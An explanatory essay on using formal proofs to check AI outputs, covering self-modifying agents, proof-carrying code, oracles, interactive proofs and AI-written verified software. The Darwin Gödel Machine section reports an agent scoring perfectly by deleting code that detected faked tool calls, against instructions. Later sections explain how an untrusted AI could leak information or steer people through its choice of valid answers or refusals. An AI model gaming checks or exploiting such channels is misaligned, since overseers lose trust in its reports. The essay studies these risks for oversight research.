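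In 2023 MIRI turned mainly to politics. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* called it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI's first objective became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and it expected policy and communications to take priority over research. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee speaking personally praised the early theoretical work as the source of many ideas that others now use, but said that the research push of 2020 and 2021, though the right bet, had produced essentially nothing.

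In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that companies grow AI systems rather than craft them, so the systems end up with goals nobody chose. They called for a worldwide halt.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Other researchers kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself but dropped the proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argued that in practice, most changes to an AI cannot be proven to be improvements. For instance, a new testing tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how the underlying model was trained. So they tried each change and measured the result.

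Each of their agents consisted of a language model and a body of Python code that gave the model its tools and instructions. The model never changed, and the agents rewrote only the Python code. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeated four steps:

1. It picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
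2. That agent studied the records of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposed a new feature and added it to a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempted 10 coding tasks. If it could still edit code, it attempted more, up to 200 for the strongest agents on one of the two benchmarks.
4. The new agent joined the archive unless it had lost the ability to edit code.

The archive kept weak agents as well as strong ones, because a change that lowers the score may make a better one possible later. Two of the changes that led to the best agent had lowered the score.

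After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned, for example, to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. Improvement was smaller when Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, or when they had the original agent make all the changes. The gains also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the system had not used. With that model, the original code scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved code 59.5%, so the improvement was not just luck on the tasks used for selection.

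These scores are good evidence that the agents became better programmers, but little evidence about whether an agent's goals would survive many rewrites, since the benchmarks did not measure that and the model itself never changed. In the 2013 discussion, Yudkowsky said he trusted statistical guarantees within their limits. For example, if someone draws 1,000 balls at random from a barrel without a failure, the next draw is probably safe too. But he doubted that tests on a weaker AI would be a fair sample of what a much more powerful one would do.

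The cheating occurred in a separate experiment. The language model sometimes made up a tool call and its result, such as a report that all the tests had passed, without running anything. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. To detect the fakes, they had the agent's code add markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through real improvements. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two rewrites by removing the code that added the markers, although its instructions had told it not to change the markers. The detection code was hidden from the agents. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see that code.

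A proof requirement would not necessarily have prevented this. A Gödel machine with this score as its utility function might have proved that removing the markers was an improvement, because removing them does raise the score. The fault was in the specification, which rewarded the absence of detected fakes even if undetected ones remained.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and reported no harmful behaviour. They also kept the archive and the rule for choosing agents outside the system's control, much as Goertzel had wanted some parts of an AI to stay fixed. Later systems have loosened such limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents, a system from the same year, can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine,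 which guides its search with a measure based on whole lines of descent, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

Proofs are being used again, but for a much narrower kind of self-modification. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes an interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs, and lets those programs change its rules. Each change needs a proof that existing programs will still give the same results, and the kernel of Lean, a widely used proof checker, must accept that proof. In the original language, for example, the expression (2 3 4) has no meaning, because 2 is not an operation. One change makes it mean 2 × 3 × 4, and Lean accepts this because existing expressions keep their values, so (+ 1 2) is still 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

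A language model can propose both the change and the proof. Programs can also change the rules for accepting changes, if they pass a similar check one level up. Lean's kernel stays fixed, so the system never has to prove its own checker reliable, a step that Löb's theorem blocks. People have to trust the kernel instead. Amin could state the property exactly because an interpreter is a written program with definite rules for what each expression means.

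## Is an untrusted AI safe if it may only output answers with checkable proofs?

Löb's theorem stops an AI from proving that its own proofs are reliable, but people can check an AI's proofs without trusting the AI at all. So instead of proving that an AI has good goals, they could refuse to accept anything from it except answers with proofs. The procedure would have four steps:

1. People write a question in a formal language, with a specification of what counts as a correct answer.
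2. The AI produces an answer and a proof that the answer meets the specification.
3. A simple proof checker, which the AI cannot alter, accepts or rejects the proof.
4. If the checker accepts the proof, people see the answer. Otherwise they see nothing.

The theorem is about the answer, so it holds whatever the AI's goals are. This is a great advantage with trained networks, whose goals nobody can state formally. But whether the answer is safe to use depends on what the specification covers and how many different answers would meet it.

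### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists first developed this arrangement for running programs from untrusted sources. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, considered an operating-system kernel that has to run such programs. The kernel could monitor each program as it runs, but that takes time. It could instead accept only programs signed by trusted authors, but those authors make mistakes.

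In Necula and Lee's method, the kernel publishes a safety policy, and the program's author attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it. Suppose the program inspects network packets, and the policy lets it read only the current packet. Wherever the program reads byte i of a packet n bytes long, the proof must show that 0 ≤ i < n. The kernel checks the proof once and can then run the program at full speed. If someone alters the program before it reaches the kernel, the proof will probably no longer be valid for it, but if the proof is still valid, the altered program also obeys the policy.

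Programs of this kind are called proof-carrying code. The program's author does the hard work of finding the proof, and the kernel doesn't need to identify the author. The proof guarantees only that the program follows the policy, so a program that never reads the wrong memory may still select the wrong packets.

### Oracles and boxes

An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses ways of controlling one and concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but is still potentially dangerous. People act on the answers they read, so a capable oracle might persuade them to give it more power. Requiring proofs makes this harder, because persuasion can't get an invalid proof past a checker.

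Two years earlier, Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, had suggested locking up an unfriendly AI, which he called Hal, and asking it to design a friendly one. His box used homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it:

1. The operators run Hal in encrypted form. Without the secret key, nobody can distinguish its computation from that of a harmless program.
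2. Hal writes the code of a new AI to an encrypted output, and the operators destroy Hal.
3. An automatic test examines the encrypted code for friendliness. The operators decrypt a single bit, which tells them whether the code passed.
4. If it passed, they run the new AI in encrypted form and decrypt only what it outputs.

Such encryption was very inefficient. An AI running on a physical computer might also affect the world in ways the designers of its box did not foresee.

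The more basic difficulty is the test in step 3. Christiano supposed, "optimistically", that researchers already had an automatic way to certify an AI as friendly. That would require a formal definition of friendliness, which Yudkowsky and MIRI never found. The scheme was meant to help people get a provably friendly AI, but they could not use it until they had solved what was probably the hardest part of the problem. Christiano expected certifying friendliness to be much easier than creating a friendly AI, but he agreed in the comments that the test was the scheme's weak point.

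Yudkowsky replied that the scheme would rarely be useful, because it required that people could prove an AI friendly even if a hostile superintelligence had built it, but could not build a friendly AI themselves. The proofs he had in mind would start with an AI built by trusted people and show that each rewrite preserved its goal, so they would not work on a finished AI from a hostile source.

Christiano answered that Hal could supply the proof along with the code, so people would need only a formal language for stating friendliness. He also argued that any theory of friendliness would provide a test for some class of programs. With Yudkowsky's theory, for example, Hal could submit a list of goal-preserving rewrites that turn a known friendly AI into the new one, and a checker could confirm each rewrite. This answers the objection about proof methods well, but it assumes that people already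 have a friendly AI to start from and a theory of which rewrites preserve its goal.

### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed the most ambitious version of the idea in *Provably safe systems*. They argued that proof is humanity's most powerful tool for controlling advanced AI, because even the most intelligent system cannot prove a mathematical falsehood. Checking a proof also takes little computation, and the checker can be short: Metamath, a language for formal proofs, has one of only 300 lines.

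They divided producing safe software into four tasks: discovering how to do something, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. AI could do all of these except the specification, which people would write with AI's help. People would also keep control of the proof checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro did not expect the finished programs to be neural networks, which they considered too messy to verify. A network would learn to do a task, and other AI tools would then work out what it had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They argued that this code need not perform worse, because networks succeed by being easy to train and have no advantage once training ends. But a person or an AI would have to understand what the network had learned in enough detail to write it as code.

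They also wanted chips, drones and DNA synthesis machines to act only when given a proof that the action was safe. Such proofs are about physical effects, so they need a mathematical model of the world as well as a specification.

No intelligence can prove a falsehood if the axioms are true and the checker is sound, though real checkers have had faults. But a proof establishes only the formal statement. If a specification leaves something out, a superintelligence could give a valid proof for the wrong program, like the one that added two natural numbers instead of returning the larger. Tegmark and Omohundro thought it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A computer could meet that specification and still admit a thief with a stolen password.

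Tegmark and Omohundro went further and argued that proof is the only path to controllable AI. Gödel's completeness theorem (a different result from his incompleteness theorems) guarantees that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in everything the axioms describe. They inferred that if a computer's safety has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI might find. This inference is reasonable for a finite machine with a complete formal description. But a proof may exist and be too long for anyone to find, so a system without a known proof may still be safe. A real machine may also differ from its description. The argument is a good reason to want proofs wherever people can get them, but it does not show that nothing else could work.

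### Proof by questioning

Checkable evidence can come from an interactive proof instead of a written one. A weak verifier questions a powerful prover and accepts or rejects a claim based on the replies.

Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. To test this, she hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend can always tell. If they are the same, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. So after 20 right answers in a row, she can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though she cannot see the difference.

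An interactive proof must be complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. Soundness means that no prover, however clever, can convince the verifier of a false claim except with some small probability, which is a slightly weaker guarantee than an ordinary proof checker gives.

The coin is essential because, as *iSMC* (2026) notes, interaction gives a verifier extra power only if the verifier uses randomness. A prover who could predict the questions could write out all the replies in advance, which would amount to an ordinary written proof. With randomness, an efficient verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomically long time. Such problems include working out who wins under perfect play in many board games, for which nobody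 knows a short written proof.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained small language models to convince a verifier of their answers. The task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 252 and 198 it is 18, and the model could prove this by giving the numbers 4 and −5. The verifier then checks that 18 divides both numbers and that

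```
4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18
```

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, which means it divides 18, so no common divisor is larger than 18. No false answer can pass both checks. In this simple case, the verifier just receives a certificate and asks no questions.

The models turned out to be much better at answering than at proving:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
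|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for proofs the verifier accepted | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers and proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Amit and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 new pairs of numbers, so the percentages describe typical inputs. The soundness guarantee covers every input and every model, including a malicious one. However, the verifier also rejects correct answers whose proofs are wrong. Such answers made up more than a third of the total in the second row. Each task also needed its own verifier and trained model.

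### When the answer depends on human judgement

The classical results on interactive proofs apply to fully specified computations, but not to tasks like checking a long contract, where a person has to judge whether each passage is acceptable. One proposed solution is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a weak judge. But debate assumes that the AIs are equally capable and that one of them is truthful.

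Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, looked for a way to verify the work of a single untrusted AI. No method can do this efficiently for every task, because if the result depends on every one of a million human judgements being right, the verifier has to check them all. The paper gives efficient methods for two special cases. In the first, the outside information has a strict algebraic structure, which a database can have after suitable encoding. In the second, the result is robust, meaning that it would stay the same even if a small fraction of the judgements changed.

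The method for robust results works roughly as follows:

1. The AI commits itself to a list of every judgement the task requires and what it says a person would decide.
2. It proves interactively that these judgements lead to its final answer.
3. The verifier picks some of the judgements at random and asks a real person about each.

Suppose the result stays the same when up to 1% of the judgements are changed. If the AI's final answer is wrong, then more than 1% of the judgements on its list must be wrong. The chance that 300 random checks miss every wrong judgement is at most 0.99^300, or about 5%. The same 300 checks are enough for a list of ten thousand judgements or ten billion.

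Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few of their judgements means little. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority view. This helps with careless readers, but not with finding one harmful clause in a contract of a thousand. Someone who reads 300 clauses at random has a 70% chance of missing it. Asking ten people about every clause does not help, because judgements about the harmful clause still make up only 0.1% of the total. The method therefore suits questions about overall quality better than questions about whether something contains a single fatal flaw.

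Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduced the work of checking by saving and restoring the AI's state. The verifier asks a question, restores the AI to its earlier state and asks another, so the AI cannot adjust its second reply to fit its first. The researchers tested this on computations that consulted a simple image classifier, standing in for a human judge, up to 67 million times. The verifier typically consulted the classifier only about 76 times. Checking the largest computation took an eighth as long as redoing it, not counting some one-off preparation. Redoing the computation was quicker when it involved fewer than about seven million consultations.

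The method needs no cryptography, so its guarantee does not depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard for computers. But the guarantee fails if the AI can store information anywhere that the rewinding doesn't reset.

Who does the checking also matters. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. Software can do this, but a tired or trusting person may not, so the guarantees do not automatically carry over to someone questioning a chatbot.

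### Choosing among correct answers

A proof shows that an answer is correct, but there may be many correct answers, and the AI chooses which one people see. Christiano noticed this in 2010. If 1,024 different answers would pass the checker, the choice can carry up to

```
log2(1,024) = 10 bits
```

of information. A yes-or-no answer can carry one bit. If the answer also needs a proof, the AI cannot choose between yes and no, because only one of them is true, but it can choose whether to reply. There are many ways to write the same proof, so the proof itself could carry far more information than the answer. The checker should therefore discard it and release only the answer.

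Ten bits is about two letters of text, which is too little to persuade anyone. The greater danger is what the chosen answer does. Suppose that 1,024 designs for a machine meet the specification, and that each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a dangerous flaw that the specification doesn't mention. Picking a design at random would carry a 0.1% risk. But there is a 64% chance that at least one design is flawed, and a hostile AI that could recognise the flaw would pick that design, with a proof that was still valid.

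The remedy is to ask a question with only one correct answer. For example, people could ask for the shortest valid design, and the first in alphabetical order if several are equally short. The AI would then have no choice, and the risk would fall back to about 0.1%, provided that short designs are no more likely than others to be flawed. However, the AI would have to prove that no shorter design is valid, which is usually much harder than proving that a particular design is valid. Interactive proofs can help, because they can establish that something does not exist without listing every possibility.

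An AI can still refuse to answer. By answering some questions and not others, it might steer people towards a plan it prefers. To guard against this, they could decide in advance what to ask after each possible response, but then they could not easily change their plans based on what they learned.

Small amounts of information also add up. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed an oracle that may choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. If nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, the two oracles could together deliver a 10-bit message that the designers never judged safe. Likewise, a thousand proved answers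 with 10 bits of choice in each could carry 10,000 bits, or about a page of text.

### Questions with no formal statement

Answers to most useful questions cannot be checked by a proof checker. Nobody can state formally what it means for a medical treatment to be worth its side effects, or for a new law to be fair. Other questions, such as what a company's profit will be next year, have exact answers but no proofs.

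For predictions like this, Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the counterfactual oracle, which relies on incentives instead of proof. On a few randomly chosen occasions, nobody sees the oracle's answer. An automatic system later checks the answer against what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. On all other occasions, people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward. Manipulating its readers therefore can't increase its reward, and it earns the most by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

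A prediction of what would happen if nobody saw it may not be what people want to know. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies, whose investors reacted to the predictions. One company would have made a profit of 6 without a published prediction, but made 7.8 after the network's prediction of 6 was published. The network's error fell to zero when investors didn't see its predictions, but not when they did.

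The counterfactual oracle can answer many questions whose answers a proof checker cannot check, but it is safe only if its only goal is its reward for the current question. Nobody knows how to show that a trained network meets this condition. The reason for demanding proofs was that they require no assumption about the AI's goals.

### Would a checkable answer be decisive?

Yudkowsky made a broader objection in 2022. He expected that somebody would soon build an AI capable of killing everyone, so a safe AI would be of little use unless it could help prevent this. He argued that if a single output were powerful enough to do so, people would be unable to check it before using it, because its effects would come through the real world, which people do not understand well enough to tell whether the results would be good.

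One reply is that a proof checker can check a proof millions of lines long, so the useful outputs are not limited to those that people can inspect. If somebody could write down the relevant physics and precise requirements, an AI might deliver a design for molecular machines with a proof that it meets those requirements, which could be decisive. But it is unclear whether anyone could write such a specification. The outputs that certainly suit a checker, such as theorems, programs and chip designs, are valuable but probably not decisive. Some of them could also do harm. For example, a checker can confirm that an attack on a computer system works, and the person who asked for it may intend to use it.

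Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal suggests another reply, that many modest results might together do what no single one could. They wanted AI to replace the software that protects computers, private data, financial systems and critical infrastructure with proved versions, so that a hostile AI would have fewer weaknesses to exploit. This would be worthwhile even if it fell short of saving the world, but it would not stop someone from running a dangerous AI without a checker. To prevent that, they proposed a global standard requiring powerful chips to run only programs with a proof of compliance. The standard would depend on governments adopting it and manufacturers following it.

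## How much AI-written code can now be proved correct?

Programs are among the AI outputs best suited to proof checking, because a program is already a formal object and people can often state at least part of what it must do. By late 2026, language models had proved that parts of more than a hundred open-source libraries cannot crash under stated conditions, and had proved much stronger properties for a few programs.

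### Write, check and repair

Most of this work follows the same loop:

1. People write a specification, or approve one that an AI has drafted, and then freeze it.
2. A language model writes a program and a proof that it meets the specification. If the program already exists, the model writes only the proof.
3. A checker accepts the proof or reports where it fails.
4. The model reads the error, changes the proof or the program, and tries again.

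Here is Hoare's division program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method Divide(x: nat, y: nat) returns (q: nat, r: nat)
  requires y > 0
  ensures x == r + y * q && r < y
{
  r := x;  q := 0;
  while y <= r
    invariant x == r + y * q
  { r := r - y;  q := q + 1; }
}
```

The lines that begin with "requires" and "ensures" are the specification. Suppose a model's first attempt leaves out the "invariant" line. Dafny analyzes a loop only through its stated invariants, so it can prove that r is less than y when the loop ends, but not that x = r + y × q. It reports that it cannot prove the "ensures" line. The model adds the invariant, and Dafny accepts the program. Dafny also checks that the loop stops, so it would report an error if the specification allowed y to be 0.

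Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, called writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, since the checker rejects any proof they get wrong.

A model might still get past the checker by weakening the specification or by assuming what it was supposed to prove. *MAGS* (Wu, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards against both. The agents that write proofs cannot edit the core specifications, and an automatic filter rejects commands such as "assume", which makes Dafny accept a statement without proof. The agents first try adding hints for the verifier, and change what the program does only if that fails.

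### Scores by language

The name "vericoding" for this kind of programming comes from Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*. They contrasted it with "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from an informal description and nobody proves anything. They gave models formal specifications in three languages and counted how often the models produced a program that the verifier accepted:

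| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The three sets of tasks were different, so the scores do not compare the languages exactly. But a large gap between Dafny and Lean is to be expected, because Dafny passes most of the reasoning to an automatic solver and needs only occasional hints, while in Lean the programmer usually has to supply much more of the proof. Adding a description in ordinary English made no significant difference.

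The best result on pure verification in Dafny, where the model doesn't have to write the program, had already risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The scores in the table are for 2025 models, which are now well out of date. Models have since written millions of lines of Lean proofs about real software.

Benchmarks have also become more realistic. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses both the vericoding tasks and Dalek Bench. In Dalek Bench, a model must complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing code repository, working with definitions and earlier results that other people wrote.

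### A compiler pass in 96 hours

Galois, a formal verification company, published an early report on longer proofs, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. In it, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, completed many complex proof steps alone but still needed a person as its "project manager".

Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, gave the same tool a larger job. A compiler translates a program in several passes, and she wanted a proof that one pass of a compiler called CertiCoq preserves the program's meaning. This pass gives every intermediate result a name. For example, it would turn f(g(x)) into something like this:

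```
let a = g(x) in
let b = f(a) in
b
```

According to the theorem, any code that produces a result when given the expression's value directly must also produce a matching result when it runs after the translated expression. Because this holds whatever code comes next, Claude could prove it for small expressions and combine those proofs into a proof for larger ones.

The proof came to about 7,800 lines of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, and took about 96 hours. Paraskevopoulou gave high-level guidance, occasionally explained a piece of reasoning in English, and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the proof herself. She had once started the same proof by hand and set it aside because it was complex and she lacked time.

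Claude had a good template, since experts had spent several months proving a closely related pass correct. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a model can adapt a difficult technique than that it can invent one. But Claude also recognised that the template's argument about programs that run forever would not work for the new pass, and proved this with a counterexample. The finished theorem covers only programs that stop.

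A compiler pass is convenient to specify because the original program determines what the translated one must do. Theorem, a verification company, used the same advantage in a project to translate a textbook's 1,276 formal statements from Rocq to Lean. According to Theorem's *lf-lean*, a tool automatically generated a theorem for each original statement, which any valid translation had to satisfy. The project took about two days of human work, while Theorem estimated that translating by hand would take 2.75 person-years.

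### From fuzz tests to proofs

Most software has no earlier version to serve as its specification, but much of it has fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and checks for crashes. Programmers write a short piece of code, called the entry point, that passes each input to the part of the library they want to test. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source software.

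Like other tests, fuzz tests can miss rare bugs. Suppose a program crashes only if four particular bytes of its input have particular values. A random input has about one chance in 4.3 billion of triggering the crash. Fuzzers improve the odds by tracking which parts of the program each input reaches, but they can still miss such a bug.

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem published a study that turned these tests into specifications. An entry point already defines which code to run and what counts as a failure, so the researchers only had to replace "these inputs" with "every input":

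```
for every input shorter than 64 MB,
the compiled program exits normally
```

A normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error (such as reading past the end of a stored list) and no failed assertion. An assertion is a check that a programmer writes into the code, so some of these specifications cover more than crashes. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

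Claude wrote the no-crash proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. They cover 239 fuzz-test entry points in 123 libraries and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET reported in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs total about 180 million lines, with around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

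That is roughly 33 lines of proof per instruction, and one line of C usually becomes several instructions. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a C compiler that experts verified, are 8 times as long as the compiler. Claude's proofs are much longer relative to the code, even though they establish a weaker property. Their length matters less than it would for a human proof like seL4's, because nobody has to read them and a model can rewrite them when the code changes.

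Trying to prove a program safe can also reveal that it is not. As in proof-carrying code, Claude had to show that the program never reads outside the data it is allowed to read. If the input sets the position to read and nothing limits it, the proof fails at that point and shows what kind of input would cause an out-of-bounds read. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of its allotted memory.

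### What the 239 proofs cover

Each theorem is about one compiled program, which contains an entry point and the library code it uses. It does not cover library functions that the entry point never calls. When Claude had to repair a bug first, the theorem is about the repaired code, so it applies to the code users run only after the library's maintainers adopt the repair. Some attempts failed, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications it could not prove.

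The programs were compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors with a relatively simple instruction set. Proofs about compiled code do not rely on the compiler, and they avoid some other gaps left by proofs about source code. For example, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified compression program and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the program relied on. However, the same source code compiles to different instructions on other types of processor, so a proof for RISC-V does not carry over to the x86 processors in most desktop computers or the Arm processors in most phones.

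Other groups have begun to fill this gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers everything a Linux process does while running one x86 program. AI models helped produce the proof, with guidance from experts. Leip notes that x86 is harder to describe mathematically than RISC-V but much more widely used.

The Anthropic proofs also depend on a model of the computer in which the program has a fixed amount of memory, runs as a single thread, contains all the library code it needs, and gets the responses from Linux that the model predicts. The theorems do not cover what happens if a real program runs several threads that interfere with one another, loads a different version of a library when it starts, or runs on faulty hardware.

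The most important limit is that a proof covers only the property it proves. A program can read a date, return the wrong month and still exit normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) discusses such errors, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. They rarely cause a failure that an automatic tool can detect, so a proof that a program never crashes usually won't rule them out.

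### Stronger specifications

A proof can rule out wrong answers only if someone has specified what counts as a right one. Sometimes a public standard already specifies much of this. In the same study, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, follows its published standard.

Python was harder, because it has no precise written definition. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the language and proved that it matched a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. To check the description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of them, and OpenNET describes the remaining 850 or so as known edge cases. The description's match with CPython has therefore been tested but not proved.

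*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes a larger project with a similar gap, because its theorems are about Lean copies of CPython's functions rather than the real program. Claude Opus 5.5 copied the functions line by line, tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then proved theorems about it. By November 2026, a second agent reviewing the work had accepted 4,071 functions, about 16% of the code that needed checking. The project also produced 418 reports of bugs in CPython itself, and about 55 of the bugs can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

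*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proved security properties of the encrypted messaging system Signal, using Signal's unmodified code, compiled for Arm processors, rather than a copy. One property, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. Another, post-compromise security, means that a conversation can become secure again after its keys are stolen. These properties are much closer to what users want than the absence of crashes is.

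An agent working with people wrote the specifications, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own, producing about 6.5 million lines of Lean. (Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, give a lower figure of over three million.) To accept the result, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, which is a tiny fraction of the total but three times as long as seL4's C code. The proofs cover only a small program that uses Signal's library for one-to-one conversations, not the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

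### How often proved code is still unsafe

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the risk lies in the specifications. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that an AI formalising a program with little human help can find bugs very effectively but does not yet establish that the code is correct. The AI also chooses the model and the specification, and either may be wrong.

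Wu and colleagues measured how much this matters. Their agents wrote formal descriptions of what library functions do, based on the official documentation. People checked a random 20% of these descriptions, and each set also had to pass a small test by accepting three safe programs and rejecting three unsafe ones. The system then produced verified versions of 220 programs, and the researchers ran separate safety tests on them:

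| Type of program | Verified | Also passed the separate safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations on graphics processors | 100 of 100 | 100 |
| Short scripts using operating-system functions | 100 of 100 | 82 |
| Control of a robot arm | 20 of 20 | 20 |

Most of the 18 failures involved privileged access or several processes running at once, which the formal descriptions did not fully capture. The robot results come from a simulator, so they show little about how a real arm would behave.

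The difference between the rows is probably a better guide than the overall success rate. People have a fairly complete list of the ways a calculation can misuse a graphics processor's memory, but a script can do harm through any file, account or program it can reach. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about the technology but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

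### What the proofs show about the AI

None of these theorems is about the AI that wrote the code or the proof. They would hold even if a hostile model had written the proofs, so they are not evidence that Claude has good goals or that the next program it writes will be safe. A model that has produced many valid proofs could still write a harmful script when nobody asks for a proof.

Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who co-wrote the study, are founders of Theorem. Agrawal told VentureBeat that the company wants everyone to be able to oversee AI programmers as capable as Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Before turning to AI-written code, Gross and Agrawal worked on proofs about trained neural networks.

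## What can be wrong when a proof checker accepts a proof?

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the papers without code. On his blog, Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard discussed how far people could trust the others. His post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code:

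1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

Verified software raises two more: whether the proved property is strong enough to be useful, and whether the code outside the proof works.

### The wrong statement

Buzzard's example of a wrong statement is this line of Lean, under the name "FermatsLastTheorem":

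```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so a Lean version of the theorem that lets a, b and c be any natural numbers is false. The statement still compiles, because Lean checks only that it is well formed.

Forgetting to exclude 0 from a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is fairly harmless, because the statement becomes false and nobody can prove a false statement with a sound checker. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone excluded 0 but accidentally added the condition that c is smaller than a. Then a^n alone is larger than c^n, and Lean would accept a very short proof of a statement that is named Fermat's Last Theorem but is much weaker.

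Anyone who knows Lean and some mathematics can spot such errors in a one-line statement, but some statements are much longer. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, doesn't yet define everything needed to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, so a recent formal version of the conjecture needed over 10,000 extra lines. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what its theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones.

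He considered the proof itself the best evidence that the definitions were right. This is reasonable for some errors. If a wrong definition left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and have no proof. But if a definition covered groups it shouldn't, the theorem might only become easier to prove.
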